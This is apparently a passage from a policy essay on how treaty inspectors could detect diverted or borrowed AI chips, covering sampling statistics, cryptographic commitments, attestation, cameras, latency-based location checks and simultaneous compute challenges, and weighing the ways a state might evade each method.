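Suppose the same *b* borrowed chips are present at two counts, and inspectors read a random fraction *f* of the serial numbers each time. They will read a given borrowed chip at both sites with probability *f*<sup>2</sup>, so they can expect about *b* × *f*<sup>2</sup> repeats.

| Borrowed chips | Share read at each site | Expected repeats | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
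| 2,000 | 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 5 | over 99% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 20 | 35% | 2.5 | about 93% |

At a site with 10,000 chips, reading 5 percent means reading 500 serial numbers. Doubling the number of readings at each site quadruples the expected number of repeats, so a moderately larger sample can make a weak test strong. Small loans are much harder to detect. In the three-site example, where the state borrowed 20 chips, inspectors would have to read about a third of the numbers at each site.

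This method needs no list from the state, so it could also help export inspectors, who often lack one. A serial number that appears at two sites doesn't prove cheating, because honest operators move chips too. Inspectors would have to check it against the transfers the operator had reported.

A careful state could avoid repeats altogether, because its staff escort the inspectors and can see which servers they read. If inspectors read 5 percent of the chips, they will read about 100 of the 2,000 borrowed ones, in about 84 of the 250 servers. The state can leave those 84 servers behind and take 84 others to the next site. Inspectors should therefore record every serial number, or at least hide which ones they record. If they recorded every number, all 2,000 borrowed chips would show up as repeats.

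The state could also leave borrowed chips where inspectors have counted them and use uncounted ones for the next visit. In the ten-site example, it has 80,000 chips left, enough to fill eight sites of 10,000 without showing any chip twice. Ten visits require 100,000 chips, so at least 20,000 of those seen must be repeats. Inspectors who read the serial numbers of 1 percent of the chips at every site, without revealing which chips, would have at least an 86 percent chance of finding a repeat.

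### Asking for listed chips

With a site list, inspectors can detect the shortfall on a single visit. Suppose the state has committed to a list of 10,000 serial numbers at site A before anyone chooses A for inspection, and 20 percent of those chips are missing. Inspectors pick 30 numbers at random and ask to see the chips. The chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.8<sup>30</sup> ≈ 99.9 percent.

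By comparison, reading 100 serial numbers at each of two sites has only an 18 percent chance of finding a repeat. If 1 percent of the chips were missing, 30 requests would reveal a missing chip only 26 percent of the time.

The state can fill every empty position at site A with working chips from site B, but the inspectors are asking for particular chips, and the borrowed ones have different serial numbers. To pass the inspection, the state has to give each borrowed chip the identity of a missing one or bring the missing one back.

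The state may find it easy to bring back a requested chip if the diverted chips are running at a secret site nearby. The 30 requests would include six missing chips on average, and the servers that hold them would fit in a van. If inspectors sent all 30 serial numbers the evening before, the state would have all night to fetch the missing chips. Inspectors should instead wait until they are inside and colleagues are watching the gates, then name one chip at a time and expect to see it within minutes. If the list of chips also gave each one's rack position, they could walk straight to it.

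In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that inspectors catalog the chip identifiers at a data center and match them to the declared inventory. Shavit proposes that the authorities keep a directory of who owns each chip, starting at the factory, and update it at each resale. The directory would also have to record which building each chip is in to detect borrowing, because a company can move chips between its own sites without any change of owner.

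### Committing to a list without revealing it

A state may not want to hand over such a list. It would show which chip models each site has, and a rival could compare the serial numbers with sales records to work out who bought the chips. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) addresses the same reluctance about military sites. It proposes that a state submit a complete declaration at the outset in a form nobody else can read, then reveal it one entry at a time.

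The technique is called a cryptographic commitment. It works like a sealed envelope. The state can't change the contents after handing it over, and the inspectors can't read them until the state opens it. The state can make a commitment with a hash function, which turns any input into a short code. The same input always gives the same code, but nobody can feasibly work out the input from the code or find a different input that produces it.

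Suppose a site has four chips, with serial numbers 1001 to 1004. The procedure, known as a hash tree or Merkle tree, has five steps.

1. The state pairs each serial number with a secret random number and hashes each pair. This gives four codes, *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>4</sub>.
2. It hashes *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> together to get *h*<sub>12</sub>, and *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub> together to get *h*<sub>34</sub>.
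3. It hashes *h*<sub>12</sub> and *h*<sub>34</sub> together to get a single code, the root. It gives the inspectors only the root and the number of chips.
4. The inspectors later pick position 3 at random. The state reveals the serial number 1003, its random number, *h*<sub>4</sub> and *h*<sub>12</sub>.
5. The inspectors hash 1003 with its random number to get *h*<sub>3</sub>, combine that with *h*<sub>4</sub> to get *h*<sub>34</sub>, and combine *h*<sub>12</sub> with *h*<sub>34</sub>. If the result matches the root, 1003 was on the list from the start, and they ask to see that chip.

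The state can't substitute the number of a borrowed chip in step 4, because the result would no longer match the root. The inspectors learn nothing about the other three serial numbers. Without the random numbers, they could hash every plausible serial number and see which one gave *h*<sub>4</sub>.

The method also works for long lists. *Trust but Verify* (2021), a paper on data privacy in transport, explains that the length of the proof grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. With four chips, the state reveals two codes besides the entry itself; with 10,000 chips it would reveal 14, and with ten million it would reveal 24.

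Hiding the lists, however, creates a new way to cheat. A state could put the same 2,000 serial numbers on the lists for both A and B, so that its borrowed chips would be on the list at either site. A computer would find the duplicates in seconds if the lists were open, but when they are hidden, inspectors need another way to check that each chip is listed at only one site.

Philippe and colleagues' design for military sites suggests a solution. Each position in their tree stands for one point on a map, and either holds a site's details or is empty. An area of 7 by 6 degrees, divided into minutes of latitude and longitude, has 151,200 positions. A national tree for chips could have one position for each serial number that manufacturers have issued, and each position would list only one site. When inspectors opened an entry on B's list, they would also open that chip's position in the national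 tree. If 2,000 of B's 10,000 entries were duplicates that the national tree listed at A, 30 checks would have a 99.9 percent chance of finding at least one.

Both sides also need to trust the random choice. A state might suspect inspectors of picking the entries most useful to their intelligence services, and inspectors can't reasonably let the state pick. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, considers a state that wants to use satellite observation to prove that some of its missile silos are empty. The state would commit to a declaration, and a public random number generator would then determine which silos it had to show. For chips, the random number should be published only once the inspectors are at the site, since the state could read it too.

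### Closing the gap that late transfers open

Operators need to be able to change the lists when they move chips, and a state could abuse this. Suppose inspectors announce at 9 a.m. that they will visit A, where 2,000 of the 10,000 listed chips are missing. At 9:30 the state reports that it is transferring the missing chips from A to B, and another 2,000 from B to A. The trucks from B arrive that evening. The inspectors then find every chip they ask for from the updated list. B is now missing 2,000 more chips than before, but the inspectors aren't visiting B.

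The most important rule is therefore that the state submits its lists before the inspectors draw the site. The state could send a new root to an electronic mailbox every night, as some fuel plants do with their stock records. Inspectors would then use the last list from before the draw. Under the 72-hour rule for new arrivals, a chip that had just joined a list would still count as belonging to its old site, and inspectors could ask to see it in either place.

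Every transfer should also change both sites' lists in the same update. Otherwise, between the two sites' reports, the chip would be on neither list if the sending site reported first and on both if the receiving site did.

Chips in transit need their own category, with limits on how many chips can be in it and for how long. Without these limits, the state in the ten-site example could declare its 20,000 missing chips permanently "in transit". Under a limit of 1 percent and three days, it could explain away at most 1,000 chips at a time, and each would have to appear at a declared site by the deadline. MIRI's draft treaty would also require 14 days' notice of planned transfers, so the 9:30 announcement would be a violation. Failed chips have to be moved sooner, but there are few of them, so negotiators could allow for them separately.

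These rules make the lists more revealing, because a series of updates shows how hardware moves around the country. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) addresses a similar problem by proposing a "Warhead Passport" for tracking individual weapons. The system combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A comparable system for chips might let a state prove that every transfer had followed the rules without saying which chips had moved. However, inspectors and diplomats would find it harder to understand than an ordinary list. An international inspectorate that both sides trusted could instead hold the lists in confidence.

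### Stickers, stored numbers and secret keys

A list of serial numbers is only as reliable as the link between each number and its chip. The table ranks three kinds of identifier by the strength of that link, from weakest to strongest.

| Identifier | How inspectors read it | What a state needs to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker or plate | By eye, even with the power off | A printer, or the label from the missing chip |
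| Serial number readable from the device | From a running server | Control of the software that reports the number |
| Attestation key | The chip signs a fresh random number | The missing chip's secret key, or a way to pass the question on to the missing chip |

Serial-number stickers stop only a state that hasn't prepared to swap them. In the Super Micro case, the conspirators allegedly put the missing servers' labels on replicas, and a state could do the same with working servers. Avellar and Grunewald call it "serial-number swapping" when someone removes the identifier from one chip and attaches it to another. If inspectors read only the labels on the outside of servers, and each label took five minutes to replace, 20 people could relabel 250 servers in about an hour. At the same rate, relabeling the 2,000 accelerators inside would take them more than eight hours, plus the time to open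 the servers.

Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn the serial number into the chip, where an inspector can read it physically and digitally. Comparing the two readings would expose a swapped sticker. But the digital reading passes through software that the state controls, and programmers who altered it for one server could copy it to all the others. At a large site, faking the digital number might be less work than replacing the stickers. Inspectors could start the server with their own software, though they would still have to trust the other electronics between the chip and their screen.

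Attestation doesn't depend on that software in the same way. NVIDIA burns a secret key into each chip during manufacture. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes this key as unique and unchangeable. Only a security processor inside the GPU can use it. The inspector sends a random number, and the chip returns a report signed with a second key that it derives from its built-in identity. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. Because the random number is new each time, the state can't replay an old answer. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations support attestation, so inspectors would need another method for older chips such as the A100.

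Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export inspectors use serial numbers as a quick screen, then confirm with attestation, which takes more time. This should work against borrowing too, as long as inspectors choose the chips for attestation at random. If they tested only chips with suspicious labels, they would never test a chip that had been relabeled neatly. When the state has relabeled 20 percent of the chips, 30 random attestations have a 99.9 percent chance of detecting the borrowing, the same as 30 requests for listed chips with honest labels.

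Some correctly labeled chips would fail too. At the rates that Cui and colleagues measured for H100 servers, about one in five inspections of 30 chips would include at least one that was out of service and couldn't respond. NVIDIA has warned that a permanent memory repair on some Hopper GPUs changes the measurements that attestation checks, so a healthy chip can fail under certain driver versions. Inspectors could set such chips aside and examine them by hand. But six failures out of 30, the average if the state had relabeled 20 percent of the chips, would be very hard to explain as bad luck.

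### Whether attestation would withstand a state

A correct answer proves that the right chip responded, but that chip may not be in the server the inspector is looking at. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that they could present an NVIDIA GPU's attestation from one computer as if it came from another. Inspectors can make this much harder by disconnecting the server from every network, checking for hidden radio links, and sending the question through their own equipment. A chip at a secret site then has no way to answer.

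Physical security at the data center, one of the usual defenses against tampering, is also weaker in an inspection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that closely guarded data centers better resist two physical attacks on protected hardware that researchers disclosed in 2025, because both require someone to install a device in the machine. That reassures a customer who trusts the company running the data center. Under a treaty, however, the guards work for the state that inspectors suspect, and they can spend months alone with the hardware.

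A state that extracted a chip's private key could pass off another chip as the original. Scher and Thiergart consider existing chips "likely insecure" against the most capable states, because the chips don't appear to have gone through extremely rigorous testing, and they estimate that better ones would take at least two years. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) say that NVIDIA's design addresses basic physical attacks but that sophisticated ones are outside its scope.

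Still, faking one identity is much easier than faking enough to pass an inspection. Gu and colleagues say that opening a modern GPU to probe its internal connections is difficult and likely to ruin it. A state that wanted to fill a gap of 2,000 chips would need nearly all 2,000 keys, because it couldn't know which chips inspectors would request. If it obtained 1,800, the other 200 would make up 2 percent of the site's list, and inspectors who requested 30 chips would still have a 45 percent chance of picking at least one of them. A method that extracted keys without damaging chips, or a stolen copy of any key records the manufacturer kept, would remove this protection.

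Inspectors can also look for signs of the attack itself. Shavit argues that most hardware attacks damage a chip in ways that are almost impossible to hide from a later physical examination. Ansari (2026) similarly argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governments should aim for chips that show evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, and that the chips don't have to be impossible to tamper with. Inspectors could take a few of the sampled chips to a laboratory if the state agreed to go without them for a while.

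Both governments would also have to trust the manufacturer. A Chinese inspector checking American data centers would rely on certificates from NVIDIA, an American company, and an American inspector checking Chinese-made chips would rely on certificates from a Chinese one. Much of NVIDIA's system is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct how it works from patents, talks and experiments. Shavit recommends open-source designs for the security component, so that each side could check them for hidden weaknesses.

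Researchers are also trying to identify chips without a stored secret. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists identifiers that are hard to fake as an unsolved problem, and mentions engraving them during manufacture or using tiny physical differences between chips. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested the use of physical differences on 24 H200s. Their program makes different parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter. The order in which they finish varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. The inspector supplies a number that changes the race, so an old result can't be reused.

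A run took about 2.9 seconds and identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time, or 100 percent with the better of two runs. At the single-run rate, checking 30 correctly recorded chips would produce at least one false mismatch about 30 percent of the time, so inspectors would need repeated runs. Tee and Happel have not yet tested the method on large numbers of chips or shown that nobody could simulate a chip well enough to copy its fingerprint. They also don't know whether fingerprints stay the same after a chip is moved or restarted. Inspectors would need to know this before using fingerprints to detect borrowed chips, since a chip that an operator had legitimately moved might no longer match its record.

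## Monitoring chips between inspections

Identity checks only show which chips are in a building during a visit. A state could send listed chips to a secret site the day after a visit and return them before the next one, and the chips would match the site list every time. Researchers disagree about how much inspectors need to see between visits.

### Surprise visits or constant watching

Baker sketched a system in 2023 that relies heavily on surprise. Inspectors arrive at random times and on short notice, and ask to see randomly chosen chips. While they work, colleagues watch the exits of rooms that have not yet been inspected. Tips, interviews and intelligence add more chances of discovery.

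Such visits could require about as much inspection as states already accept for nuclear material. Baker imagines a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, far more than exist now, in which a serious violation would require between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting it, inspectors would need to check between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year, depending on the violation's size. Baker roughly estimates that IAEA inspectors examine 140,000 items a year in nuclear inventories.

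The weak point of periodic inspections is the time between visits. Baker put the number of large data centers at 100 to 1,000 in 2023. If inspectors made 2,900 visits a year, about as many as the IAEA makes, they could visit each of 1,000 sites roughly every four months. Chips could run in secret for most of that time. To cover this gap, Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras trained on the chips and controls around the site. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, requires continuous monitoring at every declared cluster and lists resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and sensors for power, heat and network traffic as possible methods.

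Baker's proposal and Scher and Thiergart's both combine random visits with cameras. Baker's includes cameras in data centers, stores and delivery vehicles. The proposals differ on whether cameras are an extra safeguard or the main protection between visits.

How well surprise inspections work depends largely on how much warning the host gets. If inspectors can close a site's gates within two hours of naming it, even a state with loaded trucks waiting nearby would struggle to get the servers into racks in time. If the host has a day to bring inspectors to the site, as under New START, surprise inspections offer little protection against borrowing chips from other sites, and the case for cameras is strong.

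### Cameras and monitored gates

A server borrowed to stand in for a missing one has to leave one data center and enter another. Gate cameras record both movements whether or not an inspection is coming, so inspectors who come a day later can still see the trucks arrive on the recordings.

Cameras would help even if only some sites had them. Suppose seven of the ten sites in the earlier example have monitored gates. The state can't move chips in or out of those seven unseen, so it can only shuffle chips among the other three. As with three sites that share one chip model, it can fill only two of them at once. Inspectors could expose the gap by sending teams to all three at the same time, whereas without cameras they would need nine teams. The state could still fill the three unmonitored sites from a secret reserve of chips.

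This kind of monitoring has precedents. Scher and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed 13 years of monitoring at the gates of former missile factories. Inspectors could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes X-ray them, but could not go inside the plants. The IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. If a data center needed 24 cameras to cover its gates and doors, 30 data centers would need 720, about half as many as the IAEA runs.

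Gate cameras also reveal less confidential information than inspectors' visits do. They show when deliveries arrive and perhaps who sent them, but not how a company has arranged its network. Cameras inside the halls would reveal more, but they would also catch servers moving between halls. For sensitive sites, such as military data centers, the MIRI draft allows more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. A state could exploit this by concentrating its missing chips at those sites, so their gates would need especially close monitoring.

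The main limitation of cameras is that they can't see into boxes, so somebody would still have to open or scan deliveries. Keeping two people on duty at all hours takes at least nine staff per site if each works 40 hours a week.

A state could also fake the pictures. Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI can now generate false video in real time. They recommend using cameras that prove their identity with a cryptographic certificate and placing each camera in view of another. During a live session, an inspector can also ask staff to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code. They mention a nuclear monitoring system that combines cameras with laser scanners, so a cheating state would have to fool both at once.

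A simpler way to evade the cameras would be to cut their power. Ten hours without recordings would be enough to bring in 2,000 chips from a nearby site and switch them on. The cameras therefore need their own batteries and storage, and an agreement should let inspectors recount the chips immediately after any long gap in the recordings.

### Gathering chips in fewer places

Scher and Thiergart, like the MIRI draft, would also reduce the number of sites. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do, and large data centers could stay where they are. Inspectors would have fewer gates to watch, and the state would have fewer places to borrow chips from. If a state kept all its chips of one model in a single building, it would have no other declared site to take replacements from.

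Consolidation is expensive, though. A site with 100,000 accelerators in DGX B200 servers could draw about 180 megawatts before cooling, so states might have to build new halls and power lines. Consolidation also requires moving many chips legitimately, which could give a state cover for diverting some at the outset. The MIRI draft sets a 120-day deadline for consolidation and has inspectors check inventories and accompany officials during transfers.

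Governments may have a stronger objection to consolidating their chips, which is that other states could disable them more easily. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage if the chips' owner breaks the agreement, but a government that fears sabotage or a missile strike would see it as a reason to spread its chips out. Scher and colleagues add that consolidation might be unnecessary if inspectors could monitor chips securely from a distance, but in 2025 they expected the hardware for this to take another two to five years to develop.

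### Finding a chip from the time it takes to reply

The most developed proposal for remote monitoring checks a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its attestation key and returns. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

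IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains the calculation. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond. Because the signal has to travel both ways, each millisecond of round trip allows a distance of at most 100 km. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, including *p* milliseconds of processing on the chip, the distance in kilometers is

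*d* ≤ 100 × (*t* − *p*).

If a chip replies to a message in four milliseconds and spends one of them on processing, it is within 300 km of the sender. Satellite positioning is more precise, but it often fails indoors, and researchers have faked its signals with equipment that cost about $200 to build.

A quick reply is much better evidence of a chip's location than a slow one. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. A slow reply may still come from a nearby chip, because a state can easily delay it. Replies can also be slow without deliberate delay, since internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that traveled 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart.

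Estimates of how precise location checks can be vary widely. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a paper on locating internet addresses, reports accuracy to within 100 km across much of the area its system covered. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks on exported chips, claims about 50 miles (80 km).

To detect borrowed chips, inspectors need to know which moves would change the reply time by more than its normal variation. For illustration, the table assumes that reply times vary by 5 milliseconds if the landmark is abroad, 0.3 milliseconds if it is in the same city, and 0.02 milliseconds if it is in the same building. It also assumes that the chip moves directly away from the landmark.

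| Distance the chip moves | Added round-trip time | Landmark abroad | Landmark in the city | Landmark in the building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.01 ms | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| 10 km | 0.1 ms | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
| 50 km | 0.5 ms | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| 300 km | 3 ms | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | Visible | Visible | Visible |

Distant landmarks can help export officials establish which country a chip is in, but treaty inspectors need to know which building it is in. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that measurements can be very precise if the landmark is close to the device. Inspectors would therefore want a sealed landmark of their own at every declared site. A missing chip running 300 km away would take at least three milliseconds to answer the landmark at its declared site. If site B lent a chip to site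 A, the chip would no longer answer B's landmark in time.

### How a state could cheat the clock

IAPS suggests watching for changes in a chip's usual reply time, since a sudden change may mean somebody has moved it. This check would be easy to defeat on its own. A state could add five milliseconds to every reply from the first day, then remove the delay for chips it moves 500 km away, and inspectors would see no change. They should instead set a fixed maximum reply time that only a nearby chip can meet.

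A distance limit based on the speed of light in fiber can be too low, because radio signals travel faster. They cover nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a chip could be up to about 150 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time. IAPS suggests that using this safer figure over ordinary internet connections might fail to confirm more than half of the chips that are nearby. A landmark in the same building as the chips would largely avoid the problem, but it would sit on the host's property, and anyone who took control of it could forge the measurements.

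The time a chip spends processing its answer is another weakness. If a state could secretly make that step one millisecond faster, it could move the chip up to 100 km away without changing the total response time. The fingerprints that Tee and Happel tested would be far more vulnerable, because each one takes about 2.9 seconds to compute. Speeding up that calculation by 1 percent would save 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip up to 2,900 km away. Tee and Happel mention overclocking, or running a chip faster than its rated speed, as one way to do this.

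### A prototype, optional software and an unfinished bill

Avellar and Grunewald report a successful but "rudimentary" prototype of this idea on H100s, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also mentions a successful demonstration. Neither gives results showing how well the method could distinguish one data center from another.

NVIDIA has built its own software that could indicate which country a chip is in. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had demonstrated it privately but not yet released it, and that customers would choose whether to install it. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* reported that it was due to come first to the Blackwell generation. A treaty would have to make such software compulsory and ensure that no single country's company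 controlled the landmarks. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors in its products. NVIDIA denies having any.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald put the chip software at under $1 million and a network of landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. These figures are for export enforcement, and sealed landmarks in every declared building, with inspectors to look after them, would cost more.

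US law does not yet require such monitoring. In mid-November 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the Senate's annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The chip industry's trade association had called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them.

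The bill might not lead to location checks by signal delay, because the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories." Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be random, so a company could move chips before the auditors came. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. A company could prepare for an audit on a known date as easily as Crazy Eddie prepared for its annual stock count.

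### What silence can reveal

A chip in a truck or crate can't respond to a landmark. This is a serious gap for exporters, because smugglers can divert chips before anyone installs them. But it helps inspectors look for borrowed chips, because the chips have to stop responding while they are moved.

By the earlier estimates, a server moved 50 km is offline for at least two hours and ten minutes. If landmarks contacted every chip once an hour, each borrowed server would fail to answer at least two checks. Daily checks could easily fail to detect the move.

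Some servers will not respond to monitoring because they are out of service. At a site with 1,250 servers, this is true of about eight at any moment. If one such site lent 250 servers to hide missing chips elsewhere, inspectors would easily notice the gap. They would also notice if nine sites shared the loan, since each would lose about 28. But a site of that size could lend three without attracting attention. To detect loans that small, inspectors would have to look for other signs, such as servers going offline one after another or the same chips later responding from a different location.

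A state could disguise the gap in replies as a network failure. If a whole site goes offline for 12 hours, landmarks can't show whether a cable was cut or the chips were removed. Gate cameras with their own power would help show which happened. According to AI Frontiers, artificially delaying replies would make a chip's possible location suspiciously vague, perhaps covering the entire globe. An outage or delay wouldn't prove cheating, but either could help inspectors choose which site to visit next.

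Stored chips need different treatment because they never send signals. Inspectors could put numbered seals on crates of spare servers and check the seals on later visits. The MIRI draft treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until the inspecting body has certified their destruction, so a state could not explain missing chips by claiming that they had failed and been scrapped. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction.

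### Asking the owner to send in a chip

Under Avellar and Grunewald's return requests, an owner would have 24 to 48 hours to deliver particular chips to US officials. The requests would cover chips in storage as well as those in use. Officials could lend the owner replacements in the meantime. To limit the cost, the program could start in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

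A return request is somewhat like a signal-delay check, since both use travel time to limit how far away a chip could be. At 70 km an hour, a truck covers about 1,700 km in 24 hours and 3,400 km in 48. A chip's arrival on time therefore shows that it exists and has probably not gone to a distant country.

A state could still meet the deadline from a secret data center on its own territory, and pass the chips through the declared site first so that the paperwork looked right. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, which would make an unauthorized pickup riskier for a smuggler. But a state could pressure the courier or drive the chip to the declared site before the pickup.

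Inspectors would learn much more about where the chips were if they collected them from the declared building within an hour or two of the request, instead of having them sent. That would amount to a short surprise visit, however. Having chips sent is still useful for getting them to a laboratory that can check them for tampering. The requests should be few, because ten whole DGX B200 servers would weigh about 1.4 tonnes.

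### One computing challenge for every site at once

Inspectors might also be able to test all declared sites at once without visiting them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* raises the idea of verifying that chips are located together. Challenging every site in the same minute would extend this to a national count. For example, the inspecting body could publish a random number at noon, and every declared site would have to use it to complete a calculation large enough to occupy all its chips for ten minutes. No site could start early, because the calculation depends on the number.

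The challenge has to reach every site at the same time. Otherwise, as Douceur showed, one machine can reuse the same resources for each test. Timing matters even more for a computing test than for a physical count, because chips from data center B would have to be trucked to data center A to be counted there, but they could do A's calculations over a cable. If B has to finish its own calculation in the same ten minutes, it has no capacity to spare for A's.

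The challenge would measure computing power, not the number of chips. If a full site needed 10 minutes to finish, a site with 20 percent of its chips missing would need 12.5 minutes, and a site with 1 percent missing would need only six seconds more than a full site. Better software could hide the difference. If the deadline assumed that chips ran at 50 percent of their maximum speed, a site with 20 percent missing could pass by running the rest at 62.5 percent. Newer, faster chips could also stand in for missing ones. Inspectors would therefore need a calculation that better software could barely speed up, and separate answers signed by each chip.

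Undeclared chips would distort the result more. Two thousand of them in a secret data center could do the missing share of the work and send the answers by fiber. The diverted chips could do this themselves, so the challenge would interrupt their secret work for ten minutes but wouldn't show that they had left the declared site.

Inspectors could try to rule out help from chips at other sites by making each round of the calculation depend on every chip's results from the previous round. Suppose there are 600,000 rounds of one millisecond each. A signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to travel 300 km, so a site that relied on chips at that distance would need at least 2.5 milliseconds a round, or 25 minutes in all. The site could finish in 12.5 minutes by giving the extra work to its remaining chips, but it would still miss the deadline. This test would not detect help from a secret data center across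 the street. Cutting the site's outside connections during the challenge would be more reliable, but inspectors would have to be there to check.

Honest operators would lose little computing time. Ten minutes a month on 100,000 chips comes to about 200,000 chip-hours a year, or 0.02 percent of their capacity. The interruption would be harder to accept, because every AI service running on the chips would stop at the same time. Exempting a tenth of the chips to keep essential services running would leave up to a tenth uncounted.

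Nobody appears to have publicly tested this method for counting declared chips. A trial would first have to measure how much finishing times vary between sites with no missing chips. If those times varied by 2 percent, inspectors could not reliably detect the loss of one chip in a hundred.
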